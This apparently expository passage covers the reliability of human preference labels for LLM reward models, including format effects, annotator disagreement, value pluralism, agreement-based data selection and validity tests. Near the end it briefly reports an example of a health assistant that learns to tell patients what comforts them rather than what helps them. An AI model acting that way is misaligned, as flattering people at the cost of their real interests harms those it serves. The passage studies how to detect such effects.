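A stable preference between two responses shouldn't depend much on how researchers ask about it. Bansal and colleagues had workers score 1,000 responses from 1 to 7 and had other workers compare the same responses in 500 pairs. In about 60% of cases, the order implied by the scores differed from the direct comparison.

That figure includes many mild differences. In 45% of pairs, the responses tied in one format but not in the other, while the two formats gave opposite preferences in only 14%. Some of the inconsistency is also ordinary disagreement between annotators, because different people supplied the scores and the comparisons. If a tie in only one format counts as half an agreement, the two formats agree 63% of the time. By the same rule, one worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Switching formats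 therefore seems to have lowered agreement little more than switching people did, although each format's labels combined three workers and should have been steadier than one person's.

The underlying judgements were weak. The formats produced exactly the same answer only 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each format produced each answer.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) avoided the problem of different workers by having the same people score responses separately and compare them directly, at different times. The 33 graduate students judged 720 response pairs from an Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. A student's scores implied the same answer as their own comparison 60% of the time, counting ties as a third answer. This was about as often as two students matched when they compared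 the same pair (59%).

Outright contradictions were less common. Students reversed their own preference on 12% of pairs, and two students comparing the same responses had opposite preferences on 19%. This suggests many preferences were real but weak, so a small change in the question could turn them into ties.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the pairs with the most disagreement mostly differed between the two formats. They conclude that the format matters more than the responses. But with two annotators per pair, chance largely determines whether they disagree when the responses are close in quality, so the pairs with the most disagreement would differ a good deal even if the same pairs were difficult in both formats. Five or more annotators per pair would give a clearer answer.

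The format can also change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues used labels from GPT-3.5 to train one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. For each of 553 prompts, each reward model chose the best of 64 chatbot responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for comparisons and 5 for scores. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the reversal may be due to chance. If it is real, at least one format measures something other than which chatbot is more useful.

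### When people disagree because they want different things

Some disagreement can come from differences in what annotators need or value, rather than from errors. A beginner and an expert may need different explanations, and people with different values may want different answers about politics or religion. If both annotators judge carefully in such cases, forcing them to agree makes the data less accurate.

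*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument with an example from Malaysia. A chatbot asked when the country became independent could say 1957, when Malaya left British rule, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If a reward model learns from only the most popular answer, it treats the other as inferior even though many people consider it right. The paper argues that this mistakes a less popular answer for an invalid one.

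Researchers recruited 20 Malaysians from different ethnic groups and age bands, and used a language model to generate prompts on topics from local online discussions. After filtering, 107 prompts remained. Three participants judged each of three responses per prompt as acceptable or unacceptable. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to most of the participants, so selecting a single winner would discard at least one response that most of them accepted.

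However, the 79% doesn't show that the participants had distinct points of view. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If every participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would have won a majority on 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some of them reflect different local or practical concerns.

People who find several responses acceptable may still rank them in the same order. The study therefore shows that a ranking can omit important information about whether the lower-ranked response was good enough, but it can't show how much disagreement in rankings comes from values.

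Chua and colleagues cite survey data that gives stronger evidence of a real division. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, 49% supported special privileges for ethnic Malays and other indigenous groups, and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents supported equal treatment. Differences this large between groups are hard to attribute to careless answers. If annotators judged chatbot responses on the same issue, a majority label would depend mainly on which groups the annotators came from.

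Ghafouri and colleagues warn against assuming that all disagreement has this kind of cause. A reward model tailored to each annotator is useful only if annotators have stable preferences to learn. Otherwise it would learn their random choices as if they reflected values. At OpenAI, agreement rose to about 95% when researchers discussed their comparisons, which suggests that many disagreements are oversights. But people may give way in a discussion without changing their minds, so that figure probably exaggerates how much of the disagreement was error.

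### Telling noise from stable differences

Repeated judgements help to show whether annotators disagree because they choose at random or because they have different preferences. Suppose that half of all annotators choose the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and the other half choose the longer one 90% of the time. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree on 50% of pairs, the same as if everyone chose at random. But an annotator who judged the same pairs again would make the same choice 82% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random.

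In general, for a given response pair, let q be the probability that an annotator picks the left response. If repeated judgements are independent, then

self-consistency − pairwise agreement = 2 × variance of q between annotators.

In the example, q is 0.9 for half the annotators and 0.1 for the rest, so the variance is 0.16 and the gap is 0.32. A gap near zero means that people disagree with one another no more than they disagree with their own earlier answers, so stable differences in values can explain little of the disagreement. A large gap shows that annotators differ consistently, which could be because their values differ or because some of them consistently misunderstand the instructions. If annotators remember their first answers, the gap will be too large.

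A consistent annotator may still be judging a different quality from the one the researchers intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators who interpret "helpful" differently: one as informative, one as emotionally supportive and one as practical. Each could repeat their own judgements perfectly, and their disagreement with each other would look like a difference in values. Asking each one to explain a few choices would reveal the different interpretations. The researchers could then define the term or collect a separate ranking for each meaning.

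### Whether a reward model needs high agreement

If disagreement were only noise, developers would do best to train on the response pairs with the highest agreement. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with the human comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's project. Among the pairs with many votes, one split 11 to 11 and another 22 to 0. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with a range of agreement levels, and a random sample.

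The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels predicted people's choices on 1,267 new comparisons most accurately, and the model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that unanimous pairs often contain an obvious flaw, so a model trained only on those learns superficial signs of quality and misses the finer distinctions it could learn from closer pairs.

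The new comparisons were a random sample, so they also varied in agreement, which favoured the models trained on a similar mix. A more independent test compared each reward model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries in SummEval. The table shows Kendall's correlations for the most accurate version of each model. "Consistency" means that the summary matches the facts in the article.

| Training data | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
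|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Data with a range of agreement helped most with coherence and relevance, but high-agreement data was much better for factual consistency. The random sample had the best average, so these results don't support selecting pairs for a particular mix. They suggest that discarding every disputed pair does some harm, and that a dataset of mostly disputed pairs is poor training material.

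The gain from mixed data doesn't show that annotators disagreed because they held different values. Gooding and Mansoor attribute differences in agreement mainly to how far apart the two summaries were in quality, and they studied only summarisation. Developers can accept their finding about training without deciding whether disagreement comes from values or noise.

### Testing validity directly

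The most direct test of shared mistakes is to include response pairs with a checkable answer, such as two solutions to a maths problem or two programs, only one of which works. The wrong response should be plausible, and the annotators shouldn't know which pairs are tests. If pairwise agreement on these pairs is 0.75, independent errors would imply that each annotator is right about 85% of the time. If the annotators are right only 65% of the time, they must share some errors. With 100 test pairs, this 20-point gap is about four standard errors. The test doesn't cover tone or other matters of taste, and annotators who can spot errors in maths may still miss them in a legal argument.

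Showing raters the same pairs of responses again after several days detects absent or unstable preferences. The repeated pairs should be chosen in advance and include both ordinary and difficult ones, because researchers couldn't estimate how common the problem is from suspicious cases alone. Rewording the instructions for some of the repeats would also detect preferences that depend on the wording. Neither test would detect a bias towards length, since someone who always prefers the longer answer would make the same choice each time.

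Showing people the same pair of responses in both orders reveals whether they favour a position. Two annotators who always pick the left response agree 100% of the time if they see the same order, and 50% of the time if the order is randomised separately for each of them. Choosing one position more often doesn't by itself prove such a bias. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%, but they also gave the first responses slightly higher scores when they saw them separately, so those responses may have been better.

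A second panel can test whether a result depends on unwritten rules that the first panel developed. Researchers should recruit its members from a different source and have them work from the published instructions, without talking to the first panel. If agreement is high within each panel but low between them, the panels have learned to apply different standards. If it is equally high between them, other groups would probably apply the instructions in the same way. But the panels may still share a bias, particularly if both consist of crowd workers with similar backgrounds.

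Experts with more time can find errors that ordinary annotators overlook. They should check the sources and calculations in a random sample of pairs, including unanimous ones, without seeing the original votes. Agreement is a fairly good guide to the experts' considered opinion if they reverse 5% of unanimous verdicts, but not if they reverse 30%. Even with extra time, experts may disagree with one another. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, they spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports and agreed on only 55% of pairs.

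Later outcomes test whether the preferred response helped. A company could record whether users' code still worked a week later, or whether they returned with the same problem. Such records can reveal answers that pleased people without helping them. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

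To make that comparison fair, the company would need to choose at random which users receive the kind of response that annotators preferred. Otherwise, one group might do better because its problems were easier. Outcomes also depend on much besides the response, so the test needs many users. If the preferred kind of response raised the share of solved problems from 60% to 65%, the company would need almost 1,500 users in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.
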